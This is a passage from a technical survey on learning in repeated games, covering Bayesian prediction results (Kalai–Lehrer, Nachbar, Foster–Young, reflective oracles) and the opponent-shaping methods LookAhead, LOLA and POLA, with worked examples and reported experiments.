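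A player who defects at once expects a total discounted loss of 49, while one who cooperates until the other defects expects a loss of 42.6, and no other plan does better. Two players with this prior therefore behave exactly like grim trigger. Their beliefs develop as follows.

| Before round | Always defect | Stop after three | Grim trigger | Predicted chance of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
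| 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 onwards | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The predictions are uncertain in only two rounds, and the probabilities they assign to the actual moves in those rounds multiply to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the prior probability of grim trigger. The players' total error is therefore ln(1/0.3), the maximum allowed by the calculation above, and from round 5 they predict perfectly.

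A more pessimistic prior makes both players defect forever. If each player assigns 97% probability to always defect, 1% to stop after three and 2% to grim trigger, the expected loss is 49.9 from defecting at once and 50.5 from cooperating. Both players therefore defect, and they predict each other perfectly from round 2. This outcome and the earlier one are both Nash equilibria, and both are consistent with the theorem. Good prediction leads the players to an equilibrium, and their priors determine which one they reach.

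Now suppose the prior is 10% always defect, 89% stop after three and 1% grim trigger. The best plan is to cooperate twice and defect in round 3, just before the opponent is likely to stop cooperating. Its expected loss is 46.7, compared with 48.1 for steady cooperation. If both players have this prior, both defect in round 3, although each was certain that the other would cooperate. Neither player had considered the strategy "stop after two". Bayes' rule is undefined after an event of probability zero, and the theorem no longer applies.

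Adding "stop after two" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because it makes "stop after one" attractive under some priors. Kalai and Lehrer's example avoids this by including every possible stopping point, from zero rounds to never. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein explain in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that the best response to any prior over this infinite set is also in the set. Players who give every strategy in the set some probability therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

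Leike and colleagues point out that this set is fragile too, since adding tit-for-tat breaks it. Against an opponent who might be playing tit-for-tat, a player may do better by cooperating again after a defection to restore cooperation, and no strategy in the original set does that.

### Why broad priors tend to miss the best response

No prior is broad enough to satisfy the condition on beliefs for every strategy the opponent might play. Nachbar shows this for an opponent with two actions, left and right. For any method of prediction, there is a strategy that plays left whenever the method gives left a probability of at most one half, and right otherwise. Against this strategy, the method's prediction is wrong by at least one half in every round. Every player therefore cannot predict some strategies, and the question is whether the opponent's actual strategy is among them.

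Nachbar fixes a set of "conventional" strategies for each player and sets two requirements. Each player should learn to predict play whenever both use conventional strategies, and each should have a conventional strategy that is a best response to its beliefs. If both requirements hold, players with a slight preference for conventional strategies will choose them, predict each other and converge.

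A set containing only one equilibrium would meet both demands, but using it would mean assuming what the theory is supposed to explain. Nachbar therefore requires the sets to be "neutral". Roughly, they must not depend on the payoffs, the same criteria must apply to both players, and giving a player more actions must never remove strategies. If a strategy is in the set, trivial variants of it must be too, such as the same strategy with left and right swapped. For every randomising strategy, the set must also contain a pure (non-random) strategy that in each round chooses an action the randomising strategy might have chosen. Most natural limits on complexity produce neutral sets, including all strategies that remember at most the last ten rounds and all strategies that a computer program can carry out.

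Nachbar proves that in many games no beliefs can meet both demands for a neutral set. The result holds for two-player games in which no action is weakly dominant (at least as good as every other action whatever the opponent does), if the players are impatient enough. It holds at any level of patience in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and several coordination games.

The proof is easiest to follow in matching pennies. Suppose a pure strategy s is a best response to player 1's beliefs. Some strategy s′ of player 2 beats s in every round. If player 1 could learn to predict the play of s against s′, it would expect to lose every round and would switch, since tossing a coin breaks even on average. So s can be optimal only if player 1 cannot learn to predict s′. But s′ is just s with some of the actions swapped, so a neutral set that contains s also contains s′. Randomising does not help,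 because whenever a randomising strategy is a best response, so is every pure strategy it might follow.

Nachbar gives an example with three conventional strategies, which are always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss in every round. Each player gives all three some probability. One best response for player 1, who wants the coins to match, is to copy player 2's first move forever, and one for player 2 is to play the opposite of player 1's first move forever. Neither strategy is conventional, because both depend on what the opponent did. If both players start with heads, then from round 2 player 1 plays heads and player 2 plays tails, so player 1 loses every time. Having seen both a head and a tail, player 1 rules out the two constant strategies and becomes certain that player 2 is tossing a fair coin. Further tails can't change this belief. Against a fair coin both actions are equally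 good, so player 1 has no reason to stop playing heads.

Fictitious play has a similar defect, since it is equivalent to Bayesian learning by an impatient player who is sure that the opponent ignores history.

The theorem limits what broad priors can guarantee, but it does not imply failure in every case. Nachbar writes that failure "cannot be ruled out" but does not say how likely it is. The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is dominant in a single round, and Kalai and Lehrer's set of stopping points is also not neutral. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the impossibility result to a more general condition on the diversity of beliefs.

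Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires too much. For play to converge, players need to be able to learn only their opponents' optimal strategies, not every strategy in the conventional set. Norman shows that, under this weaker requirement, players can rationally learn equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. The objection is good where players have compatible interests. In matching pennies, however, player 1 most needs to be unpredictable to an opponent who plays optimally, and there is a separate argument that prediction fails in such games.

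### Uncertain payoffs

Nachbar's result depends on what counts as a reasonable set of strategies. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, obtained an impossibility result without restricting the players' priors or methods of prediction. Instead, they change the game by adding a small random amount to every payoff in matching pennies before play begins, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Each player learns its own payoffs but not the other's, and the payoffs stay fixed throughout play.

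Suppose that player 1 now gets 1.03 when both coins show heads and 1.02 when both show tails. It gets −0.98 if it plays heads against tails and −1.01 if it plays tails against heads. If p is the probability it gives to heads, it is indifferent between its actions only when

1.03p − 0.98(1 − p) = −1.01p + 1.02(1 − p),

which means p = 50/101, or about 0.495. At any other value one action is better, and a rational player chooses it with certainty.

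In the first case, players care only about the current round. A player's prediction depends on its initial beliefs and the moves so far, but not on the random part of anyone's payoffs, because neither player can see the other's payoffs. There are only finitely many possible histories of each length, so the method of prediction can produce only countably many values of the prediction p. The probability that randomly drawn payoffs make a player indifferent at any of those values is zero, so both players choose a definite action in every round. If both also predicted accurately, each would know the other's action, and whichever player was about to lose would switch. So in every round at least one of them is predicting badly.

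Patient players are harder to analyse because they might give up some payoff now to gain more later. Foster and Young show that good prediction would still force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact indifference that has probability zero. Their theorem applies to any finite two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all use every action, once its payoffs are changed by small random amounts, and it covers all discount factors below one. For almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability one, some player's average squared prediction error does not approach zero, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

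Kalai and Lehrer's theorem remains valid, but its condition on beliefs must fail in Foster and Young's game, since the players know their own payoffs and respond optimally. A player may know exactly how an opponent with random payoffs behaves on average, but the particular opponent it faces has one set of payoffs out of a continuum and does not randomise.

The result depends on perfect optimisation, so it does not apply to a player who randomises between two almost equally good actions. It also concerns what the players can predict, and Foster and Young note that the long-run frequencies of actions may still approach an equilibrium, as they do under fictitious play in matching pennies. Each player's behaviour is uncoupled, meaning that it cannot depend on the other's payoffs, so neither player can calculate an equilibrium in advance.

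### A large set that contains its own best responses

The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same set. This is hard when the players are computer programs, because each program must choose its best response by predicting an opponent that may be trying to predict it. In matching pennies, if each program could work out the other's definite move, both would win, which is impossible.

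Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can consult about one another. Each query specifies a program, an input and a number p. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The program in the query may itself consult the oracle.

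The oracle avoids the paradox because it can answer at random. A program might ask the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, and then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the two outputs are equally likely, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A mixed equilibrium solves the same problem in matching pennies.

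The strategies that a program can carry out with the help of such an oracle include all computable strategies. Leike and colleagues prove that they also include the best responses to a very wide class of priors over the set. By Nachbar's theorem, this set cannot be neutral. It seems to fail the condition that every randomising strategy must have a pure counterpart. In matching pennies, for any pure strategy in the set, the set also contains one that beats it in every round. A best response to a prior covering the whole set therefore has to take its random choices from the oracle, and no program could carry out a pure substitute for it.

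In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, correct and extend this work. They state that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on games whose rules the players do not know. They supply the missing proof that, in a known repeated game, Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the oracle-based strategies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

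In an unknown game, a grain of truth is not sufficient, because a Bayesian player may wrongly believe that some action leads to a permanent loss, never try it and so never find out. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This makes the player explore enough to correct such errors, and if all players do it, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε > 0. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two such players need not learn to cooperate in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

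These results do not conflict with Foster and Young's. Wyeth and colleagues assume that the game comes from a countable set of computable games, whereas Foster and Young draw payoffs from a continuum, where any countable set has probability zero. The oracle also gives the players something in common before play starts, like the equilibrium that all AWESOME agents must compute in advance. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs.

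There is also no practical algorithm yet, because no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that one is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answers, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The theorems show that optimal play and accurate prediction are compatible over a very large set of strategies, but they give no bound on how long two real learners would need.

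### Subjective embedded equilibrium

In all the work described so far, a player treats the opponent's strategy as something separate from its own choice. Meulemans and colleagues proposed a different starting point in 2025. Their "embedded" agents use one model to predict everything in their experience, including their own actions. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, describe the equilibrium concept that goes with this approach. A set of policies and predictive models forms a subjective embedded equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

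- Each agent's policy is a best response according to its own model.
- Each model is exactly right about the histories that the agents' policies actually produce.

An embedded agent's model can be wrong about anything that never happens. Kalai and Lehrer's players can also have false beliefs about untried moves, but those beliefs are about what the opponent would do afterwards, and some opponent strategy would always make them true. In an embedded agent's model, the agent's own action can also be evidence about what the other agent is doing at the same moment.

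In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, agents can be in a subjective embedded equilibrium without being in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each of two agents has a model in which the other cooperates if it cooperates and defects if it defects. Each expects a loss of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so both cooperate, and their observations match their models. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that defected would find the other still cooperating and lose nothing. Because the moves are simultaneous, no strategy of the other player could make either agent's belief true, so Kalai and Lehrer's construction is not available.

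The same freedom also allows much less appealing outcomes. In repeated matching pennies, the players could take turns winning on a fixed schedule, each convinced that deviating would make them lose every later round. This is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, although either player could gain by deviating. Claiming that agents have reached such an equilibrium is therefore much weaker than claiming that they have reached a Nash equilibrium.

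Weis and colleagues connect the concept to a training method called Predictive Policy Improvement. An agent trains a network to predict sequences of actions, observations and rewards. When it plays, the agent multiplies the network's predicted probability for each of its own actions by exp(βQ), where Q is the network's predicted return for that action and β is a positive constant. It then rescales the results to add up to one. This makes actions with better predicted returns more likely. The agent then trains the network again on the resulting games.

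At a predictive equilibrium, this loop can stop changing the models, because no agent can improve its model given the data that the current models generate. If each model has to be the best possible one, such an equilibrium may not exist for neural networks. Weis and colleagues prove that, under standard continuity assumptions, one does exist if the definition requires only that no small change to a model's parameters would improve it to first order, or if agents may randomise over models. They also prove that if the models predict the resulting play perfectly, the outcome is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. With perfect prediction, the network's predicted action probabilities equal the agent's actual ones, so reweighting them by exp(βQ) must leave them unchanged, which is possible only if all the actions the agent ever takes have the same predicted return.

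The proof is less informative about actions that the agent never takes. It fills in the model's untested predictions by assuming that each of these actions leads to the worst possible reward forever. This shows that some set of beliefs would justify the agent's behaviour, but not that the trained network has those beliefs. An agent might also never take an action simply because the action's predicted probability is zero, and multiplying zero by exp(βQ) still gives zero, however good the action would be.

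Weis and colleagues found that agents trained this way learn to cooperate in some experiments, but their equilibrium theorems do not explain why. The theorems prove that there are points where training could stop, but not that training reaches one from a given starting point.

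## Models of how an opponent learns: LookAhead and LOLA

Bayesian players try to identify a strategy that their opponent has followed from the start. A gradient learner instead changes its policy at every update, but anyone who knows its loss, parameters and learning rate can easily calculate its next update. LookAhead and LOLA both use that calculation. LookAhead treats the opponent's next step as fixed, while LOLA also accounts for the agent's own influence on that step.

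### One objective, two rules

Take two players with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and write ∇₁ and ∇₂ for gradients with respect to each. If player 2 is a naive learner, its next step is Δθ₂ = −α∇₂L₂. Player 1 can try to reduce the loss it will have after that step,

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

which for small steps is approximately L₁ + ∇₂L₁ · Δθ₂. Letcher and colleagues obtain both rules by differentiating this expression with respect to θ₁. The product rule gives three terms:

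1. ∇₁L₁ is the gradient that a naive learner would follow.
2. (∇₂₁L₁)ᵀΔθ₂ corrects that gradient for the opponent's move. The mixed derivatives ∇₂₁L₁ measure how player 1's slope changes as θ₂ changes, so this term gives the slope at the point where player 2 is about to be.
3. (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂L₁ measures influence. It multiplies the effect of θ₁ on player 2's step by the effect of player 2's parameters on player 1's loss.

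LookAhead treats Δθ₂ as a fixed number, so the third term vanishes. LOLA differentiates through Δθ₂ and keeps all three. For all players together, the two rules replace the simultaneous gradient ξ with

LookAhead: (I − αH_o)ξ

LOLA: (I − αH_o)ξ − αχ

where I is the identity matrix. Player 1's part of the shaping term χ is (∇₂₁L₂)ᵀ∇₂L₁.

Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA without the middle term because they wanted to focus on shaping. Their rule was ξ − αχ, with separate step sizes for the agent and its opponent. Letcher and colleagues restored the term, and "LOLA" usually means the full version. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the idea beyond parameters. It splits an agent's gradient into a direct term and a shaping term for any internal state that the opponent updates, and applies this split to the opponent's beliefs.

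Zhang and Lesser (2010) introduced LookAhead, the older rule, in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*. They studied two-player games in which each player has two actions, so a single probability describes each player's strategy. They proved that if both players use LookAhead with infinitely small steps and a short enough prediction, their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in every such game. Plain gradient ascent guarantees only that the players' average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. The strategies also converge if one player uses LookAhead and the other is a naive learner.

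The prediction has to be short because a long one can trap the players. Suppose two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match, and that player 1 currently plays A while player 2 plays B. Each would gain by switching, so each predicts that the other will move toward switching. In Zhang and Lesser's rule, a prediction length of 0.6 makes each player forecast a 60% chance that the other will switch, so staying looks better. Neither player moves, and both earn nothing forever, even though this is not a Nash equilibrium. Any prediction length below one half avoids this trap.

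### The bilinear game again

In the game with losses L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy, naive learners spiral away from the equilibrium at the origin. A short calculation shows that learners who anticipate each other's updates spiral towards it instead.

Player 2's naive step adds αx to y, so player 1's anticipated loss is x(y + αx). LookAhead treats the added αx as a constant and gets the slope y + αx. LOLA differentiates the whole expression, xy + αx², and gets y + 2αx. For player 2, the anticipated loss is −(x − αy)y, and the slope is −x + αy for LookAhead and −x + 2αy for LOLA. Each player then steps against its slope with step size α, which gives the following updates.

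| Rule | New x | New y | Squared distance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | x − αy | y + αx | 1 + α² |
| LookAhead | (1 − α²)x − αy | (1 − α²)y + αx | 1 − α² + α⁴ |
| LOLA | (1 − 2α²)x − αy | (1 − 2α²)y + αx | 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴ |

The cross terms cancel as before, so the last two factors are the expanded forms of (1 − α²)² + α² and (1 − 2α²)² + α². LookAhead's factor is below 1 when α < 1, and LOLA's is below 1 when α < √3/2 (about 0.87). Within those limits, the players converge from any starting point.

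For example, if the players start at (1, 0) with α = 0.1, one step takes naive learners to (1, 0.1), LookAhead players to (0.99, 0.1) and LOLA players to (0.98, 0.1). Their squared distances from the equilibrium are then 1.01, 0.9901 and 0.9704, which match the formulas. After a full circuit of about 62 steps, naive learners are 37% further from the equilibrium than when they started, LookAhead players are 27% closer and LOLA players are about 60% closer.

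If only player 1 looks ahead and player 2 is naive, both with the same α, the players circle the origin on an ellipse forever. They converge only if player 1 predicts further ahead than the step the players take. This is consistent with Zhang and Lesser's theorem, since any prediction is longer than an infinitely small step.

LOLA converges faster here only because it applies the same correction twice. Both H_oξ and χ equal (−x, −y), so the middle term and the shaping term are identical. The two terms are identical in every two-player zero-sum game, because substituting L₂ = −L₁ turns one formula into the other. The original LOLA, which had only the shaping term, therefore takes the same step as LookAhead in these games, and LookAhead converges whenever the original LOLA does.

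### How shaping can lead to cooperation

In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma the two terms differ, and shaping matters. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability a after the opponent has cooperated and b after the opponent has defected. Tit-for-tat has a = 1 and b = 0. Suppose also that the opponent's own moves do not depend on history. Cooperating once costs the opponent one point immediately and raises the chance that player 1 cooperates next round by a − b, which is worth two points to the opponent. With discount factor γ, its net gain is

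−1 + 2γ(a − b).

At γ = 0.96 this is positive only if a − b exceeds about 0.52. Players who start close to random have a − b near zero, so the opponent's gradient points towards defection. A LookAhead player treats the opponent's predicted step as fixed and responds to it. A LOLA player also accounts for how a and b change that step. Raising a and lowering b makes the opponent learn to cooperate more, or at least to defect more slowly, and each extra cooperative move by the opponent gives player 1 two more points. The shaping term therefore pushes player 1 towards tit-for-tat. Letcher and colleagues found that LookAhead agents, which lack this term, mostly defect.

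### The original experiments

Foerster and colleagues ran the experiments described earlier, on the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and repeated matching pennies, in two versions, one where the agents calculated exact gradients and one where they estimated them from sampled games.

| Learners | Tit-for-tat score | Average reward in the dilemma | Equilibrium play in matching pennies | Standard deviation of reward in matching pennies |
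|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

Naive learners with sampled gradients had a tit-for-tat score of 20%, even though their reward was the same in every run and close to that of mutual defection. Defecting in situations where tit-for-tat would also defect apparently counts towards the score, so 20% is roughly the minimum.

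Matching pennies is zero-sum, so the original LOLA makes the same updates there as LookAhead, and its 98.8% result is evidence for anticipation. LOLA's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is evidence for shaping, since the shaping term is all that the original rule adds to a naive learner's update.

Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learner in the dilemma, using exact gradients. In this experiment, two naive learners averaged −1.99 and two LOLA agents averaged −1.04. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. An agent therefore gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever rule its opponent uses. A naive opponent also gains from the switch, but by less.

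If LOLA exploits naive learners, a more sophisticated rule might exploit LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tried a second-order version that assumes its opponent is a LOLA agent. Against ordinary LOLA it averaged −1.17, less than the −1.04 an ordinary LOLA agent gets against the same opponent, and its opponent's reward also fell, to −1.14. They took this as an encouraging sign that LOLA would not start an arms race. But they tested only gradient-based rules, and left open whether an adversary could exploit LOLA by searching more widely.

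In a round-robin tournament, LOLA faced four established methods: two kinds of Q-learner (which estimate the value of each action), policy hill-climbing, and WoLF. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average reward in the prisoner's dilemma and ranked near the middle in matching pennies. None of these opponents takes the gradient step that LOLA predicts, so the prediction can be useful even when it is wrong in detail.

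The last experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid and collect coins of either colour. An agent earns one point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Two agents that take every coin they can therefore have an expected score of zero, and both do better if they leave each other's coins alone. The policies were recurrent neural networks. Over ten runs, naive learners collected coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour.

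Later work casts doubt on that figure. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report that bugs in the original code, including one that always broke ties in favour of the red agent, make the results irreproducible. In their corrected version, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect. The researchers had also changed the gradient estimator, the network and the length of the games, so the bugs may not explain the whole difference.

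### Estimating the opponent's parameters

In the experiments described so far, each LOLA agent could read its opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that has to infer them. The agent records the opponent's actions and the situations in which it took them, then chooses the parameters θ̂₂ that make those actions most probable:

θ̂₂ = argmax Σₜ log π(uₜ | sₜ; θ₂).

Here π is the assumed form of the opponent's policy, uₜ its action at time t and sₜ the situation. For a memory-one strategy, the agent estimates the probability of cooperation in each situation by counting. If the opponent cooperated in 30 of the 40 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, the estimate for that situation is 75%. The agent then uses θ̂₂ in place of θ₂ in the LOLA update. Because the opponent keeps learning, the agent keeps refitting the model to the most recent data.

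In the Coin Game, this version collected its own colour about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for agents that could read each other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to noise and bias in the estimated parameters. They also point out that an agent can never recover the exact parameters of a neural network from its behaviour, because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering the units in a layer changes the weights but not the network's actions.

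Lee, Wang and colleagues note in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) that a LOLA agent needs not only a model of the opponent's policy but also the opponent's payoffs and learning rule to work out the opponent's next learning step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists two more limitations: LOLA relies on second derivatives, which are very noisy when estimated from samples, and it considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

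### Policies that behave alike but learn differently

Zhao and colleagues found a deeper problem with inferring parameters. LOLA's update depends on how the parameters represent a policy, as well as on the policy itself. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability σ(θ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. If we instead use the parameter φ = θ/2, the same policy is written σ(2φ). But the gradient with respect to φ is twice as large, and each unit of φ counts for two units of θ, so the predicted step changes the opponent's behaviour four times as much and the shaping term is also four times as large.

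An agent that sees only actions cannot tell which description is correct. LOLA is therefore ill-specified when the agent has to infer θ₂, because the update depends on an arbitrary choice about the form of the opponent model. The agent's own parameters cause a similar difficulty. Zhao and colleagues gave two networks with the same architecture different weights that produced the same policy, and a single LOLA update made their policies very different.

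Their remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures the size of a step by how much behaviour changes. Player 1 chooses the new policy π₁′ that minimises

L₁(π₁′, π₂′) + β_out D(π₁, π₁′),

where D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones, and β_out sets the penalty for moving. The predicted reply π₂′ comes from the same kind of problem. It minimises L₂(π₁′, π₂′) + β_in D(π₂, π₂′), so it depends on π₁′, and player 1 takes that dependence into account. Every term is a function of policies alone. If each problem has a unique solution, policies that behave alike therefore lead to new policies that behave alike. LOLA is what remains if we replace both losses with straight-line approximations and measure distance by the squared change in parameters.

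Solving these problems exactly is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues use approximations that take many small gradient steps before settling on each update. They tested one of these, "outer POLA", in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with memory-one policies. Each policy was either a table with one parameter per situation, a neural network, or a transformed table. The transformation doubles the parameter for having cooperated while the other player defected, and subtracts the result from each of the other parameters. The transformed table can still represent every policy that the ordinary table can. The table below gives the probability of cooperating in each situation after training, averaged over 20 runs.

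| Method and policy form | First round | After both cooperated | After defecting against a cooperator | After cooperating with a defector | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, transformed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
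| POLA, table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| POLA, transformed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

In the same game and with the same learning rule, LOLA learns perfect tit-for-tat with an ordinary table, but with the transformed table its agents cooperate only after the other has just exploited them, and two such agents defect forever. POLA reciprocates with both tables and with neural networks, though its approximations are not fully invariant and its neural networks are more forgiving than tit-for-tat. LOLA failed with neural networks at the original payoffs, but its networks mostly reciprocated when Zhao and colleagues raised the return on cooperation by a fifth.

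A further test varied only the form of the agents' opponent models and kept their own policies as ordinary tables. LOLA learned to reciprocate when the model was a table or a neural network and failed only when it was a transformed table, while POLA succeeded with all three. The objection to LOLA is therefore correct in principle, but in this game ordinary opponent models did no harm, and most of the damage came from how the agent represented its own policy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary models did no harm because the opponent's predicted step usually points towards defection in every situation, whatever the parameters.

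POLA also did better than LOLA in larger problems. In a version of the dilemma where policies depend on the whole history of play, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against an opponent that always defects, whereas LOLA agents often learned to defect against everyone. In the Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative score. Agents that had to infer each other's policies did about as well in the dilemma and slightly worse in the Coin Game.

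These opponent models had unusually favourable conditions. Between policy updates, the agents played 200 batches of 2,000 games, each lasting 50 rounds, so each agent saw its opponent make 20 million moves before the opponent's policy changed again. This largely removes the moving-target problem, but few agents outside a simulator could collect so much data. Training was also slow, with a single Coin Game run taking about a day on one graphics processor.

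### Games with more than one objective

Opponent models have also changed what agents converge to in games that have no Nash equilibrium. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2020) studies games whose payoffs have two components, such as price and delivery time. Both agents receive the same pair of numbers but value it differently. Agent 1 prefers lopsided payoffs because its utility is the sum of the squares of the two components, while agent 2 prefers balanced ones because its utility is their product. Each agent applies its utility function to its average payoff over many rounds.

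One of the games shows why an equilibrium may not exist. Each agent chooses L or M. The payoff vector is (4, 0) if both choose L, (0, 4) if both choose M, and (2, 2) otherwise. If the agents choose L with probabilities p and q, the average payoff is (2(p + q), 4 − 2(p + q)). Agent 2 wants the two components to be equal, so it always wants p + q to equal 1, while agent 1 wants p + q to be as far from 1 as possible. If agent 1 always plays L, agent 2 responds with M, agent 1 then prefers M, and agent 2 switches to L. Randomising ends this kind of cycle in matching pennies, but not here, because mixing produces the balanced averages that agent 1 dislikes.

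An agent in these games does not know the other's utility function, so it cannot derive the other's gradient. Rădulescu and colleagues instead estimate the other's learning step from data. Each agent measures the other's action frequencies over 100 rounds in which neither policy changes, then compares successive estimates to see how the other's policy has moved. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a smooth function from a few examples, to predict that movement from both agents' policies. The agent can then differentiate the prediction with respect to its own policy, as LOLA requires.

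The experiments compared several learners in five games, three of which have Nash equilibria, with 30 trials of 3,000 episodes each. In those three games, LOLA agents with full information about each other reached an equilibrium about 98% to 99% of the time, and agents that used the Gaussian process did similarly well. Simpler learners without opponent models usually reached an equilibrium too, so in these games the models mainly affected which equilibrium the agents reached. One game has two equilibria: the first gives the agents utilities of 17 and 4, and the second gives them 13 and 6. When only one agent modelled the other's action frequencies, play shifted towards the equilibrium that agent preferred.

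The results differed more in the two games without equilibria. In the L-or-M game, LOLA agents settled on playing each action about half the time, with or without full information. In the other game, which has three actions, agent 1 divided its play between its two extreme actions and agent 2 settled on the middle one. Rădulescu and colleagues identify both outcomes as approximate correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. The agents reached these outcomes without a mediator. Actor-critic learners, which also estimate the value of actions, reached outcomes that favoured agent 2, whether or not they predicted the opponent's learning step.

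The even split in the L-or-M game is a correlated equilibrium only if agent 1 evaluates its payoffs separately for each recommended action. Judged by its long-run average payoff, the split is the worst point agent 1 could choose given agent 2's behaviour. It gives an average payoff of (2, 2), which is worth 8 to agent 1, while always playing L would give (3, 1), which is worth 10. Learning can still stop at the split because both agents' gradients are zero there. If play moves slightly away, agent 1's gradient pushes it further out and agent 2's pulls it back. Anticipation can make agent 2's pull the stronger of the two, because agent 1 expects agent 2 to undo part of any gain, while agent 2 expects agent 1 to make the imbalance worse. The experiments fit this explanation, since the agents converged to the even split more easily when they looked more steps ahead.

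Rădulescu and colleagues did not include a plain policy-gradient learner without a model. The agents that found a compromise differed from the actor-critic learners in both their basic learning method and their use of predictions, so the experiments do not show how much of the result comes from learning awareness.

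## Why LOLA can push agents away from an equilibrium

The shaping term helps LOLA agents cooperate in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can also push them away from an equilibrium they have already reached. In some games, both agents then do worse than two naive learners would. Letcher and colleagues discovered this and built a game small enough to calculate the whole effect by hand.

### The update at a fixed point

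When two agents are at a fixed point of the game, ξ = 0. The LOLA update is (I − αH_o)ξ − αχ, and its first term is a matrix multiplied by ξ, so only −αχ remains. LOLA agents therefore move away from the fixed point unless χ is also zero there. LookAhead agents stay at the fixed point because their update consists of the first term alone.

If each player controls one number, x for player 1 and y for player 2, player 1's part of χ is

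χ₁ = (∂L₁/∂y) × (∂²L₂/∂x∂y).

The first factor is player 2's effect on player 1's loss. The second is how much player 2's gradient changes when x changes. Neither factor has to be zero at an equilibrium. The condition ξ = 0 means that ∂L₁/∂x and ∂L₂/∂y are zero, so neither player can gain by a small change of its own. It does not restrict ∂L₁/∂y. At most equilibria player 1 would be better off if player 2 moved in some direction, and a LOLA agent changes x by α²χ₁ to move player 2 in that direction.

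### Why the problem needs mixed motives

In a two-player zero-sum game, L₁ = −L₂, so ∂L₁/∂y equals −∂L₂/∂y, which is zero at a fixed point. If both players have the same loss, ∂L₁/∂y equals ∂L₂/∂y, which is also zero there. In both kinds of game, χ is therefore zero at every fixed point, and LOLA agents that start at one stay there.

In *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, Letcher (2018) proves that the identity χ = H_oξ, which holds everywhere in two-player zero-sum games, also holds when any number of players share one loss. LOLA then reduces to (I − 2αH_o)ξ, which is LookAhead with a prediction twice as long. Letcher deduces that LOLA converges locally to stable fixed points in both classes of game if α is small enough and H is invertible at the fixed point.

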